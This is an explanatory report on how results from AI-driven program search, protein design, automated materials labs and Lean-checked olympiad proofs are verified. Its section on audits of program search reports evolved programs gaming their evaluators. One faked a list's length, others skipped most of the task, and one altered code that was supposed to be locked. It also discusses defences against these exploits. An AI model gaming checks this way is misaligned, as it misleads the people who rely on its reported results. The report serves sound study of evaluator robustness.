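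A common flaw is to test a condition at a few sample points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose we want the smallest c for which x² − 0.7x + c is never negative, and the evaluator tests only multiples of 0.1. A search for the smallest c will arrive at 0.12, because

x² − 0.7x + 0.12 = (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4),

which is zero at 0.3 and 0.4 and positive at every other multiple of 0.1. But at x = 0.35 it equals 0.05 × (−0.05) = −0.0025. The true answer is 0.1225.

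Testing more points makes the error smaller without making the evaluator sound. There are several better repairs.

A sound check uses exact arithmetic and covers every case. Here we can rewrite the expression as (x − 0.35)² + (c − 0.1225), which is zero or more for every x exactly when c is at least 0.1225. A computer can do this with fractions, which avoids rounding. Exact arithmetic on the sample points alone would not help, because the values there really are zero or more.

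**An evaluator can bound the error between sample points.** For x between 0 and 1, the curve's slope is never steeper than 1.3. Every x is within 0.05 of a multiple of 0.1, so the curve can't fall more than 1.3 × 0.05 = 0.065 below its value at the nearest sample point. An evaluator that requires at least 0.065 at every sample point is sound on this range, but it is stricter than necessary and rejects any c below 0.185. With sample points 0.001 apart, the same method accepts c = 0.12315, which is much closer to the true threshold.

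Georgiev and colleagues wrote that if they tried the integral problem again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of equal width. The quantity they were scoring would then change linearly between grid points, so its lowest value could be found by checking only the grid points and the ends of the range, which form a finite list.

**A score is safer if it can only be too low.** One popular test problem asks for 26 circles that don't overlap, inside a square with sides of 1, with the largest possible sum of radii. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) explain in *ThetaEvolve* that some evaluators allow overlaps of up to a millionth to make room for rounding errors. Every radius can then grow by half a millionth, which adds 0.000013 to the sum. The sums reported for two leading systems differ by less than 0.000001. Wang and colleagues shrink the circles slightly after the search to remove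 the overlaps. Taking a millionth off every radius lowers the sum by only 0.000026, and their result still beat AlphaEvolve's by about 0.0001.

The 11-dimensional arrangement of balls raised a similar problem. The search used rounded decimals, so the mathematicians then had to show that an almost valid arrangement could be made exactly valid. One way is to describe each ball's direction from the centre by a vector with large whole-number coordinates. For every pair of vectors, a computer checks that the distance between their tips is at least the length of either vector. The side joining the tips is then the longest in the triangle they form with the centre, so the angle at the centre is at least 60 degrees and the two balls don't overlap. There are 175,528 pairs, and comparing the squared lengths involves only whole numbers.

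None of this helps if the evaluator calculates the wrong thing. Another problem involved the largest absolute value of a function, meaning its largest distance from zero in either direction. AlphaEvolve's evaluator found the largest value first and then removed any minus sign. If the function's values were 1 and −5, it would use 1 instead of 5. As Wang and colleagues point out, this is a different problem, and AlphaEvolve's reported record of 1.4557 is for that problem. The same function scores substantially worse with the corrected formula.

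### Audits of program search

Gaming the evaluator is common in everyday use. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. In Python this takes three lines:

```
class Points(list):
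    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

If a program returns an empty list with code that reports its length as a million, an evaluator that uses this length to count the points will get a million. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but the code in the answer runs during the check. ThetaEvolve instead makes each program save its answer to a file, which a separate, protected evaluator then reads. If the evaluator treats the file purely as numbers, the answer can't redefine its length or anything else.

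AlphaEvolve's interface includes an AI critic that looks for known loopholes before an experiment starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found it useful, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. The mathematicians usually ran a short experiment, looked at what it produced, fixed the evaluator and started again.

Evaluators for practical software seem especially easy to exploit. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for ways to spread work evenly among the specialised parts, or "experts", of a language model. One program scored well by giving 97 percent of the experts zero weight. Such exploits were more common and harder to spot when the language model writing the programs could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make limited edits.

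A rule against editing some of the code helps only if software enforces it. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the task was to choose which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The evaluator never checked that the choice fitted the limit, and the search found a program that exploited this. A later program altered code that was supposed to be locked. The researchers threw out that result and reported an earlier program.

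*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined five evaluators and found that three accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run of a scheduling task, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit. In a task to plan cheap data transfers across a network, the evaluator took its network data from the program's own answer, so it could calculate a fraction of the true cost. Rerunning such a program gives the same false cost, and the only way to catch the error is to compare the network in the answer with the real one. The evaluators for two geometry problems, one of them circle packing, examined the submitted object itself and served as controls.

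Peng and colleagues audited their runs on bin packing and factory scheduling and found that no program or agent had gained access to the evaluator or the hidden test cases. The setup left little room for abuse. The agents worked in a folder that contained neither the evaluator nor its data. In the packing task, as in FunSearch's, a program could only rank the bins that had room for an item, so it could not submit an invalid packing. However, Peng and colleagues did not isolate the programs from the rest of the computer, and error messages, which they restricted only later, could have leaked information about the hidden cases during these runs.

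Some systems use another AI to look for exploits. In the one described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent reads every program that passes the evaluator. If the agent suspects an exploit, the program can't be used as a model for later ones. Otherwise, the collection can fill with variants of a single exploit that has a very high score. But the second agent can be wrong, so its approval is weaker evidence than an exact check of the final object.

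### Searching with a fast check, accepting with a slow one

An exact check may be too slow to run on every candidate. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, ran into this when they used AlphaEvolve to prove that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. One of these, MAX-4-CUT, is to divide the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee more than about 98.7 percent of the maximum number of such links, down from the previous bound of 98.83 percent.

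Proofs of this kind use *gadgets*, small structures that translate one problem into another. A classic gadget replaces the condition "a or b or c" with ten simpler conditions, which involve an extra variable z:

- a, b, c, z
- not both a and b, not both a and c, not both b and c
- a or not z, b or not z, c or not z

If at least one of a, b and c is true, the right choice of z satisfies seven of the ten conditions, but if all three are false, no choice satisfies more than six. Anyone can confirm this by trying all 16 combinations of values. Because of this gap, a method that came close enough to satisfying the maximum number of simple conditions would reveal something about the original, harder problem.

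AlphaEvolve's gadget for MAX-4-CUT is a network of 19 points, with up to 1,429 parallel links between some pairs. Each point can be in any of four groups, so there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, combinations. Checking them all is feasible once, but far too slow for a search that has to score many gadgets. Nagda and colleagues therefore had AlphaEvolve evolve the checking program too, rewarding faster versions.

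AlphaEvolve might have found a checker that was fast because it was wrong, so the researchers tested each new checker on a collection of artificial networks and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Either safeguard alone let wrong checkers through, but the two together seemed to be enough when people inspected the results. The largest networks were too big to solve by brute force, so for those the researchers used the answers from earlier fast checkers that had passed the same tests. The final checker was about 10,000 times faster than the original and took around a second per gadget.

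All this is reasonable evidence that the fast checker works, but not proof. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan say in *AI as a research partner* (2025) that they checked the final gadgets again with the original brute-force program, so the theorem doesn't depend on the fast checker. A mistake in the fast checker could only have made the search overlook a good gadget or waste time on a bad one.

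## Designed proteins and automated laboratories, 2021 to 2026

Experiments are slow, so researchers try to do fewer of them or do them faster. Protein designers often use a structure predictor such as AlphaFold in place of the first experiments, and make only the proteins it scores highly. Some materials laboratories use robots to run experiments and software to interpret the results. Both shortcuts have let wrong answers through. A search can find proteins that a predictor wrongly scores highly, and an X-ray measurement may fit a well-known material as well as the new one researchers hoped to make.

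### Proteins that fooled AlphaFold

Designers can use AlphaFold to invent proteins by changing a sequence of amino acids until it gets a high confidence score, a method they call *hallucination*. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used it to design single proteins and rings of two to seven identical chains:

1. Start with a random sequence of 65 to 130 amino acids.
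2. Give AlphaFold 2 as many copies of the sequence as the ring should have. Score the prediction for confidence and for how evenly the copies are spaced.
3. Change the sequence at random and score it again. Keep changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that doesn't.
4. Continue for a few hundred steps.

The search produced a wide variety of shapes, many unlike any natural protein. Wicky and colleagues chose 150 designs with high confidence scores and made them in bacteria. Hardly any dissolved in useful amounts, which is a common sign of misfolding. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the expected number of chains and the expected mix of coils and sheets.

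Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had found *adversarial sequences*, which get high confidence scores although the real chains behave badly. Researchers had already seen this with image classifiers, where searching for a picture that the program labels confidently can produce one that resembles nothing real. AlphaFold's good record comes mostly from natural proteins, so it is weak evidence that the score is reliable for a sequence that a search has adjusted hundreds of times to raise it. The leaky evaluators in program search failed for the same reason.

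Hallucination has sometimes worked better. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, a review, reports that 62 of 129 proteins designed this way with an earlier network, trRosetta, dissolved and had the expected kind of structure.

### A separate network for the sequence

The predicted shapes were reasonable, but the sequences were a problem. Wicky and colleagues kept the backbones and used another network, ProteinMPNN, to replace the sequences. In *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) trained the network on measured structures to predict which amino acids belong on a given backbone. For natural backbones, it predicted the natural amino acid 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Rosetta, a standard program based on physical energies.

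ProteinMPNN does not optimise AlphaFold's score, so it does not push sequences towards ones that AlphaFold misjudges. AlphaFold still checked the new sequences, but only 24 to 48 per backbone, so a bad sequence had far fewer chances to score well by mistake than it would over hundreds of optimisation steps.

The median yield of dissolved protein rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of culture. Of 96 new designs, 71 (74 percent) dissolved well, 50 (52 percent) were about the right size, and a more precise measurement confirmed the right number of chains for at least 21 (22 percent). Wicky and colleagues tried to crystallise 19 designs and obtained structures for seven, which differed from the predictions by a median of only 0.6 Å.

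They could have caught most of the bad sequences without laboratory tests. A second structure predictor, an updated version of RoseTTAFold, gave low confidence to most of the original sequences and high confidence to almost all of ProteinMPNN's. Sequences adjusted to score well on one network often score poorly on another. But all these networks were trained on the same public collection of structures, so they may share some errors, and a designer who optimised against both predictors would lose the benefit of the second.

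### What a hit rate measures

Many designers want *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target such as a molecule on a virus. They usually report binding strength as the concentration of binder at which half the target molecules have one attached, so a lower figure means tighter binding. A good binder has a figure of a few nanomolar (nM), or billionths of a mole per litre.

Before the recent AI methods, designed proteins rarely bound their targets. Carcelén, Peñas-Utrilla and colleagues (2026), in *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, recall an earlier project that designed thousands of proteins to bind the part of the Covid-19 virus that attaches to human cells. Fewer than 0.1 percent of them bound detectably. *BindCraft* (2024), which introduced a design program built on AlphaFold 2, reported success rates of 10 to 100 percent.

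Some hit rates give the share of designs that work, while others give the share of targets for which at least one design works. *BoltzGen*, which introduces another design program, reports laboratory tests of nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, against nine targets unlike any protein with a known bound structure. Testing at most 15 designs per target yielded nanomolar binders for 66 percent of the targets. The share of designs that worked could be much lower. If every design had a 7 percent chance of working, 15 tries would produce at least one success about 66 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.93¹⁵ ≈ 0.66.

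Success also depends heavily on the target. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, outside users applied BindCraft, without adjusting it, to peptides, which are shorter than the small proteins it was built to design. They obtained binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, WDR5, but detected no binding for the immune proteins PD-1 and PD-L1.

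A high confidence score for a protein's own shape is weak evidence that the protein will bind its target. Carcelén and colleagues made 22 binders for the Covid-19 target with older, physics-based methods. AlphaFold 2 predicted the intended shapes with average confidence scores of 90 or more, yet none of the 22 bound measurably. The first 11 dissolved well and did not stick to each other, but they barely bound the target. The other 11 had larger and greasier contact surfaces, and either failed to dissolve or stuck to each other. Scores for the whole complex of binder and target did not reliably separate these failures from ten binders known to work. The team then made one of the failures less greasy away from its contact surface, after which it bound weakly but measurably.

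Each laboratory test settles only part of what people want to know about a design:

| Test | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility | Cells can make the protein and it stays dissolved | Its shape |
| Size | The right number of chains stick together | How they fit together |
| Crystal structure | Where the atoms are in a crystal | Whether the protein does anything useful |
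| Binding to a purified target | It attaches, and how tightly | Whether it does so on a living cell, and with what effect |
| Response of cells in a dish | It changes what the cells do | Whether the intended binding is the cause, and whether a patient would benefit |

*Accurate binder design using BindCraft* describes designed proteins that reduced the binding of allergy antibodies to birch allergen in samples from patients. This result is closer to a treatment than binding to a purified protein is, but it doesn't show that the proteins would relieve hay fever.

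### 12,000 designs for one target

The Bits to Binders competition tested protein designs in human immune cells. Doctors treat some blood cancers with *CAR-T cells*, a patient's own T cells with an added receptor that recognises the cancer. For the competition, Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues (*Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, 2026) asked 28 teams to design the part of the receptor that attaches to CD20, a protein on lymphoma cells.

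They put the designs into T cells, mixed the cells together and grew some of the mixture with CD20-bearing cancer cells and some without. After two weeks they counted each design by its DNA. A design that made T cells multiply whether or not cancer cells were present would become more common in both groups, so they called a design a hit only if it was at least twice as common in the group with cancer cells. There were 707 hits, or 5.9 percent of the designs, and teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 percent.

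Kosonocky and colleagues then tested ten of the strongest hits one at a time. Three did no better than ordinary T cells, and two of the three had barely any receptor on their surface. Some of the other hits were probably flukes too, so they call the figure of 707 "likely an upper bound".

The other seven designs made T cells multiply and release signalling molecules when they met the cancer cells. But all seven also killed cancer cells that lacked CD20, and only four killed significantly more of the cells that had it. When Kosonocky and colleagues measured binding to purified CD20, only three designs attached detectably. The design with the clearest measurement bound at 643 nM, about 370 times more weakly than a standard antibody fragment (1.75 nM). Only two designs both bound CD20 detectably and killed significantly more of the cells that had it.

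A design that fails a binding test may still bind CD20. The test used the designed piece without the rest of the receptor, and many weak contacts on a cell may add up to a strong one. Tighter binding also isn't always better, because T cells that bind too strongly can become exhausted. But some of the designs may have worked for reasons unrelated to CD20, and researchers could not tell that from growth alone.

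The teams had ranked their designs by expected success, often using scores from structure predictors. No team's ranking had a significant positive correlation with the hits, and two teams' rankings had a significant negative one. Designs from teams that used ProteinMPNN or a close variant were hits about twice as often as the rest, but 54 percent of them disappeared during the experiment, compared with 2 percent of the others. Teams also differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate ProteinMPNN's effect.

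### The A-Lab's 41 materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders with little human help. In November 2023 its developers announced that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted (Chemistry World, 2024).

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory works. The researchers chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but that did not appear in a large database of known crystals. AI models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half the product was the intended compound, software picked another recipe.

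The atoms in a crystal form regular layers, which reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, so a plot of brightness against angle has peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. In the A-Lab, neural networks proposed which compounds were in the powder. A second program then did *Rietveld refinement*, which calculates the pattern those compounds would produce and adjusts their spacing and proportions to match the measured one.

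A good match shows that the proposed compounds could have produced the pattern. It doesn't show that nothing else could.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected to the A-Lab's results on social media. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

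Their main objection concerned the arrangement of atoms. The calculations behind the predictions assign each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar elements often share the same positions at random. Chemists already knew such *disordered* versions of many of the A-Lab's targets. Only the order was new in those targets, so evidence of a discovery had to include evidence that the atoms were ordered.

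One target was Mg₃NiO₄, with magnesium and nickel atoms in a regular arrangement. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix at random in any proportion, and the spacing of the crystal changes steadily with the mixture. It is 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å for pure nickel oxide. The sample had a spacing of 4.203 Å, so the share of nickel among the metal atoms was about

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.

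That is close to the one in four that the formula requires. But a regular arrangement would have produced an extra peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, and the peak was missing. The sample had the right ingredients in the right amounts, but it was a kind of mixture that chemists had studied for years.

In another compound, the question was whether the tin and antimony atoms were ordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 electrons, only one fewer than an antimony atom. The predicted ordered compound and the known disordered one therefore produce almost identical X-ray patterns, and even a perfect fit could not show which one was present.

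Leeman and colleagues examined 36 samples that the A-Lab's developers had classed as full successes, two of them made with human help. They found at least one fault in 35:

- For 24, a disordered version was already known and there was no evidence of order.
- For 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly.
- For 8, the developers had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
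- Three were already in the database of known crystals.

The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and did not claim that their own fits were definitive. They complained more broadly that the A-Lab had looked for evidence of its target compound without properly testing whether known compounds could explain the same pattern.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023 with more data that he argued confirmed the A-Lab had made the compounds. He conceded, as quoted in Chemistry World, that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He added that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do with its data.

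*Nature*, which had published the paper, issued a correction on 19 January 2026. In this *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because the software's training data had included it by mistake. They also reanalysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive from X-rays alone. Reviewers checked this work. The paper now reports 36 successes out of 57, or 63 percent, and its title no longer contains the word "novel". (These are not the same 36 samples that Leeman and colleagues counted.)

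The corrected paper counts a sample as a success whether its atoms are ordered or disordered, because the original calculations can't represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. A disordered Mg₃NiO₄ therefore counts as a success, although by the critics' standard it is a known material. Both judgments can be right because they concern different claims. The correction supports the claim that robots and software can often make a chosen compound, at least in a disordered form. It drops the claim that drew most of the attention, that the A-Lab had discovered dozens of new materials.

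### Testing the rival explanations

An experiment tests a claim only if the result would be different under rival explanations. Researchers therefore have to think of those explanations first, then add controls that can tell them apart. Dauparas and colleagues did this with a designed protein that bound a target called Grb2. When they changed single amino acids that the design needed to contact the target, the binding disappeared, whereas a protein that was merely sticky would probably have kept binding.

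Repeating an experiment in the same way guards against chance errors but not against limits in its design. Kosonocky and colleagues ran each condition of their large screen three times, but all the T cells came from one donor, so the repeats can't show whether another person's cells would respond the same way. Replication in another laboratory, preferably with a different method, is more like running a proof through a second, independently written checker. No such replication took place in the A-Lab dispute. The critics and the developers both reanalysed the original X-ray patterns. Reanalysis can expose a misreading, but not a problem that only a fresh sample or another kind of measurement would show.

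The confusion over order and disorder also arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new compound. A laboratory made it in a disordered form. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) reports that chemists had first described this material in 1971 and that MatterGen's training data included it.

Ceder's group has since written software that looks for rival explanations. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries combinations of known compounds containing the right elements. It adds one compound at a time, refines the fit, and stops when another compound no longer improves it enough or when there are five. It then lists every combination that fits well, including any that would make a supposed new compound a mixture of known ones. If several fit about equally well, a person has to choose between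 them or run another kind of test, such as measuring which elements are in each grain with an electron microscope.

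## AlphaProof and olympiad proofs checked in Lean, 2024 to 2026

Lean can check a proof in seconds or minutes without an expert, so developers can use it to train an AI as well as to check its answers. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to write Lean proofs by having it attempt millions of problems and learn from the attempts that Lean accepted. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together scored as many points as a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A year later general-purpose AI models did better with proofs written in ordinary language, which people had to mark.

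### Training on Lean's verdicts

People had written too few Lean proofs for an AI to learn much from them, but there are plenty of problems in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company trained its language model Gemini to translate problems into Lean and gave it about a million of them. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the AlphaProof paper that *Nature* published in November 2025, reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, many for each problem. Gemini translated only the statements, and AlphaProof had to find the proofs.

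AlphaProof treats a proof as a game, much as AlphaTensor treated matrix multiplication. The position is the list of goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic:

1. A neural network that has already studied Lean's main library suggests tactics for the current goal and estimates how promising they are.
2. Lean runs a tactic and returns the goals that remain, or an error.
3. A search program follows the promising lines further, building a tree of partial proofs.
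4. When no goals remain, Lean checks the whole proof. If Lean accepts it, the network trains on it and becomes more likely to suggest similar tactics.

Some tactics split a goal in two, as `apply And.intro` did in the small theorem about "r and s and r". Unlike a chess player, who needs only one good move, the prover must then prove both parts. The search therefore judges a split by its harder part, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on the design.

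AlphaProof also trained during the contest. When it was stuck on a problem, it generated variations, tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from its successes until it could solve the original. Boulay, Moulin and Chai report hundreds of thousands of variations per problem, including simpler cases (such as only even numbers), more general versions and related lemmas. Nobody had ever solved most of these variations, but Lean can check a proof without a known solution to compare it with.

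### Mistranslated problems

Gemini often got the translation wrong. Problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad shows how easily this can happen. The task is to find every pair of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of

aⁿ + b  and  bⁿ + a

stops changing once n is large enough. The only such pair is a = 1, b = 1. Suppose a translator leaves out the word "positive", so that a can be 0. If a is 0 and b is 5, the two numbers are 5 and 5ⁿ, and their greatest common divisor is always 5. The claim that only (1, 1) works is now false.

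This mistake would do no harm in training. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean would accept a disproof based on 0 and 5. That disproof is valid for the statement Lean received, so the network learns a correct argument. As *AlphaProof and the IMO* points out, the developers just needed many problems stated in Lean. The translations did have to stay fairly close to real contest problems, because practice on trivial or meaningless statements would teach little.

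In a contest, disproving a mistranslated statement would earn no points. A mistranslation that made a hard problem easy would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof of the easier statement and the score would go up. The developers therefore translated the 2024 problems by hand. Even the original wording can be uncertain. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of Lean statements of past olympiad problems, warns that online copies of the original questions often contradict each other.

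### Four problems out of six

AlphaProof solved problems 1 and 6, both in algebra, and problem 2, in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, in geometry. Neither system solved problem 3 or 5, both in combinatorics. Two former gold medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave each of the four solutions the full seven points. The total of 28 was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

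The comparison with students is loose because contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, joked in the discussion *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) that the students would also have solved far more with three days.

AlphaGeometry 2 was much faster, solving problem 4 in 19 seconds once it had the problem in formal language. A language model suggests points and lines to add to the diagram, and a second program, rather than Lean, works out what follows from fixed rules of geometry. For problem 4, the model suggested a point E on a certain line such that angle AEB was a right angle, which created the similar triangles needed for the proof. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false conclusion if the rules are right. *Gold-Medalist Performance in Solving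 Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system could solve 84 percent of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 54 percent for the first AlphaGeometry.

Four of the six problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and the correct one was among them every time, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025). AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. The Lean statements that DeepMind published include the answers, but people did not supply those answers.

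The right answer to problem 5 was not enough to produce a proof. The problem asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters. People find the idea of a strategy natural, but stating the problem in Lean requires defining an attempt, what the snail knows after each one, a strategy as a rule that turns this knowledge into the next attempt, and what it means for a strategy to be certain to work. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that the team took more than a day to state the problem, and AlphaProof then made no progress on it.

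### Induction on the number 12

The key to problem 2 is the number ab + 1. Let a = 2 and b = 3, so that ab + 1 is 7. When n is 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7. When n is 6, they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7. This pattern repeats every time n increases by 6, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

The general proof uses the same idea. Since a and b share no factors with ab + 1, the remainders of their powers on division by ab + 1 repeat in cycles. We can therefore find an n as large as we like for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1. One step earlier,

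a(aⁿ⁻¹ + b) = aⁿ + ab,

which leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, namely 0. So ab + 1 divides aⁿ⁻¹ + b, and by the same argument it divides bⁿ⁻¹ + a. If the greatest common divisor has stopped changing by then, ab + 1 must also divide the next pair, aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a. These leave the same remainders as 1 + b and 1 + a, so ab + 1 divides both b + 1 and a + 1. It is too big for that unless a and b are both 1.

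AlphaProof found this idea, but its Lean proof shocked the experts who read it. Floris van Doorn called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The one for problem 2 starts with an induction on the number 12, which AlphaProof wrote as (10)+2. Induction normally proves a claim for all whole numbers by proving it for 0 and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. But the theorem has nothing to do with 12. The same trick works on the small theorem from the start of this report:

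```
theorem tiny (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  induction (12 : Nat) with
  | zero => exact ⟨hr, hs, hr⟩
  | succ k ih => exact ih
```

The case for 0 is the whole theorem, because the number doesn't appear in the claim. The other case is "if the theorem is true, then the theorem is true". The induction is pointless but valid. Lean's kernel checks whether the finished proof term has the right type, and an unnecessary induction on 12 doesn't change that.

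Readers offered two explanations for these useless steps. One compared them to the careless moves DeepMind's Go program made when it was winning, since a larger margin earned no extra reward. Myers suggested that the steps might give the network more time to "think", as filler words sometimes do for language models. Van Doorn thought a student who handed in the same proof would probably get full marks, since olympiad markers forgive unnecessary steps if the proof contains the right argument.

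The oddities in problem 2 are mostly on the surface, but the proof for problem 6, which only five contestants solved, is strange all the way through. The problem concerns functions f on the fractions for which, whatever x and y are, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the largest number of different values f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single function. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down, gives two values: 0 for r = 1 and −2 for r = ½. The hard part is proving that no function gives more than two.

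People usually start by proving general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice. *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports no such steps in AlphaProof's solution, which repeatedly applies the two equations and works through a long series of cases. DeepMind's Lean experts added comments to help readers follow it. The theorem is as certain as it would be with an elegant proof, but this proof does little to help a mathematician understand why it is true.

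Kim Morrison, one of the Lean experts in Wieser's 2024 discussion, thought such proofs would be useful anyway. Mathematicians often want to know whether a smaller statement is true, because it might help with a bigger problem. If a machine proved the smaller statement, they would know to continue, even if nobody read the proof.

### Gold medals without Lean

General-purpose language models were poor at proofs until 2025. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* attributes this to their training, which relied heavily on problems with short answers. A program can check a final number, but that check doesn't catch a flawed argument that reaches the right number.

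In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for gold, with solutions written in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's solutions, according to *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), and IMO markers assessed Google's. Neither model solved problem 6. In *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), a Lean user admitted that the assumption that success would come through a formal proof system had "turned out to be weak".

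*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the markers found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. It also quotes a reader who thought one of Google's proofs was good but found OpenAI's proof of the same problem impenetrable. So a solution in ordinary language can also be hard to understand, and the marker then has to struggle through it.

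Publicly available models did much worse. Outside researchers marked attempts by these models at the 2025 problems, and none of the models would have won even a bronze medal because their proofs were full of logical mistakes.

Other companies stayed with Lean. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved five of the six problems formally, and ByteDance also produced Lean proofs. Harmonic's proof of problem 1 is about 96,000 characters long, 15 times the length of AlphaProof's proof of problem 1 the year before, though the problems were different.

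These results don't show whether the general models had overtaken AlphaProof. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, the five problems they solved in 2025 were all significantly easier than the hardest one AlphaProof solved in 2024, and the one they missed was significantly harder.

### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) announced perfect scores on that year's olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants managed this, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and they had to answer by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules banned human help and that the companies sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. Deedy Das, an investor,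 gave the same problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42.

Formal provers had improved just as fast. In early 2025 the best score on PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam, an American university contest, translated into Lean, was about 1.5 percent, according to *AlphaProof and the IMO*. In December 2025 Axiom Math's AxiomProver attempted the new Putnam paper as students were sitting it. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that it proved all 12 problems in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. One problem concerned the centre of the circle through a triangle's corners, the kind of geometry that DeepMind had left to a separate program in 2024.

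### Marking by people and by Lean

Proofs in Lean are harder to write than proofs in ordinary language, but easier to check. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives figures for each proof. For the first problem, AxiomProver ran for 110 minutes, processed 7 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and produced 652 lines of Lean. A good student's solution to such a problem might fill a page, but someone who knows the subject has to read it to check it.

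Markers also make mistakes, and these matter more when an AI can make unlimited attempts. If only one of a model's 1,000 attempts is right and a marker accepts one in 50 wrong proofs, about 95 percent of the accepted proofs will be wrong. Using an AI marker costs less but doesn't change this calculation, and if it misses the same errors as the model that wrote the proofs, repeating the marking won't help much. AlphaProof could keep trying for days because a sound checker accepts no wrong proofs.

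However, Lean also rejects good mathematics. It gives no partial credit, while an olympiad marker can award a point or two for a promising start. AlphaProof's developers gave it an extra day on problem 3, hoping it would prove an intermediate result worth one point, but it failed. Formal proofs can also stop working when the software changes. One reader copied an AlphaProof proof of a Putnam problem from the *Nature* paper's supplement and got an error, because a tactic called `field_simp` had since changed. The proof still works with the version of Lean that DeepMind used. This kind of failure is annoying but safe, because it never leads Lean to accept a bad proof.

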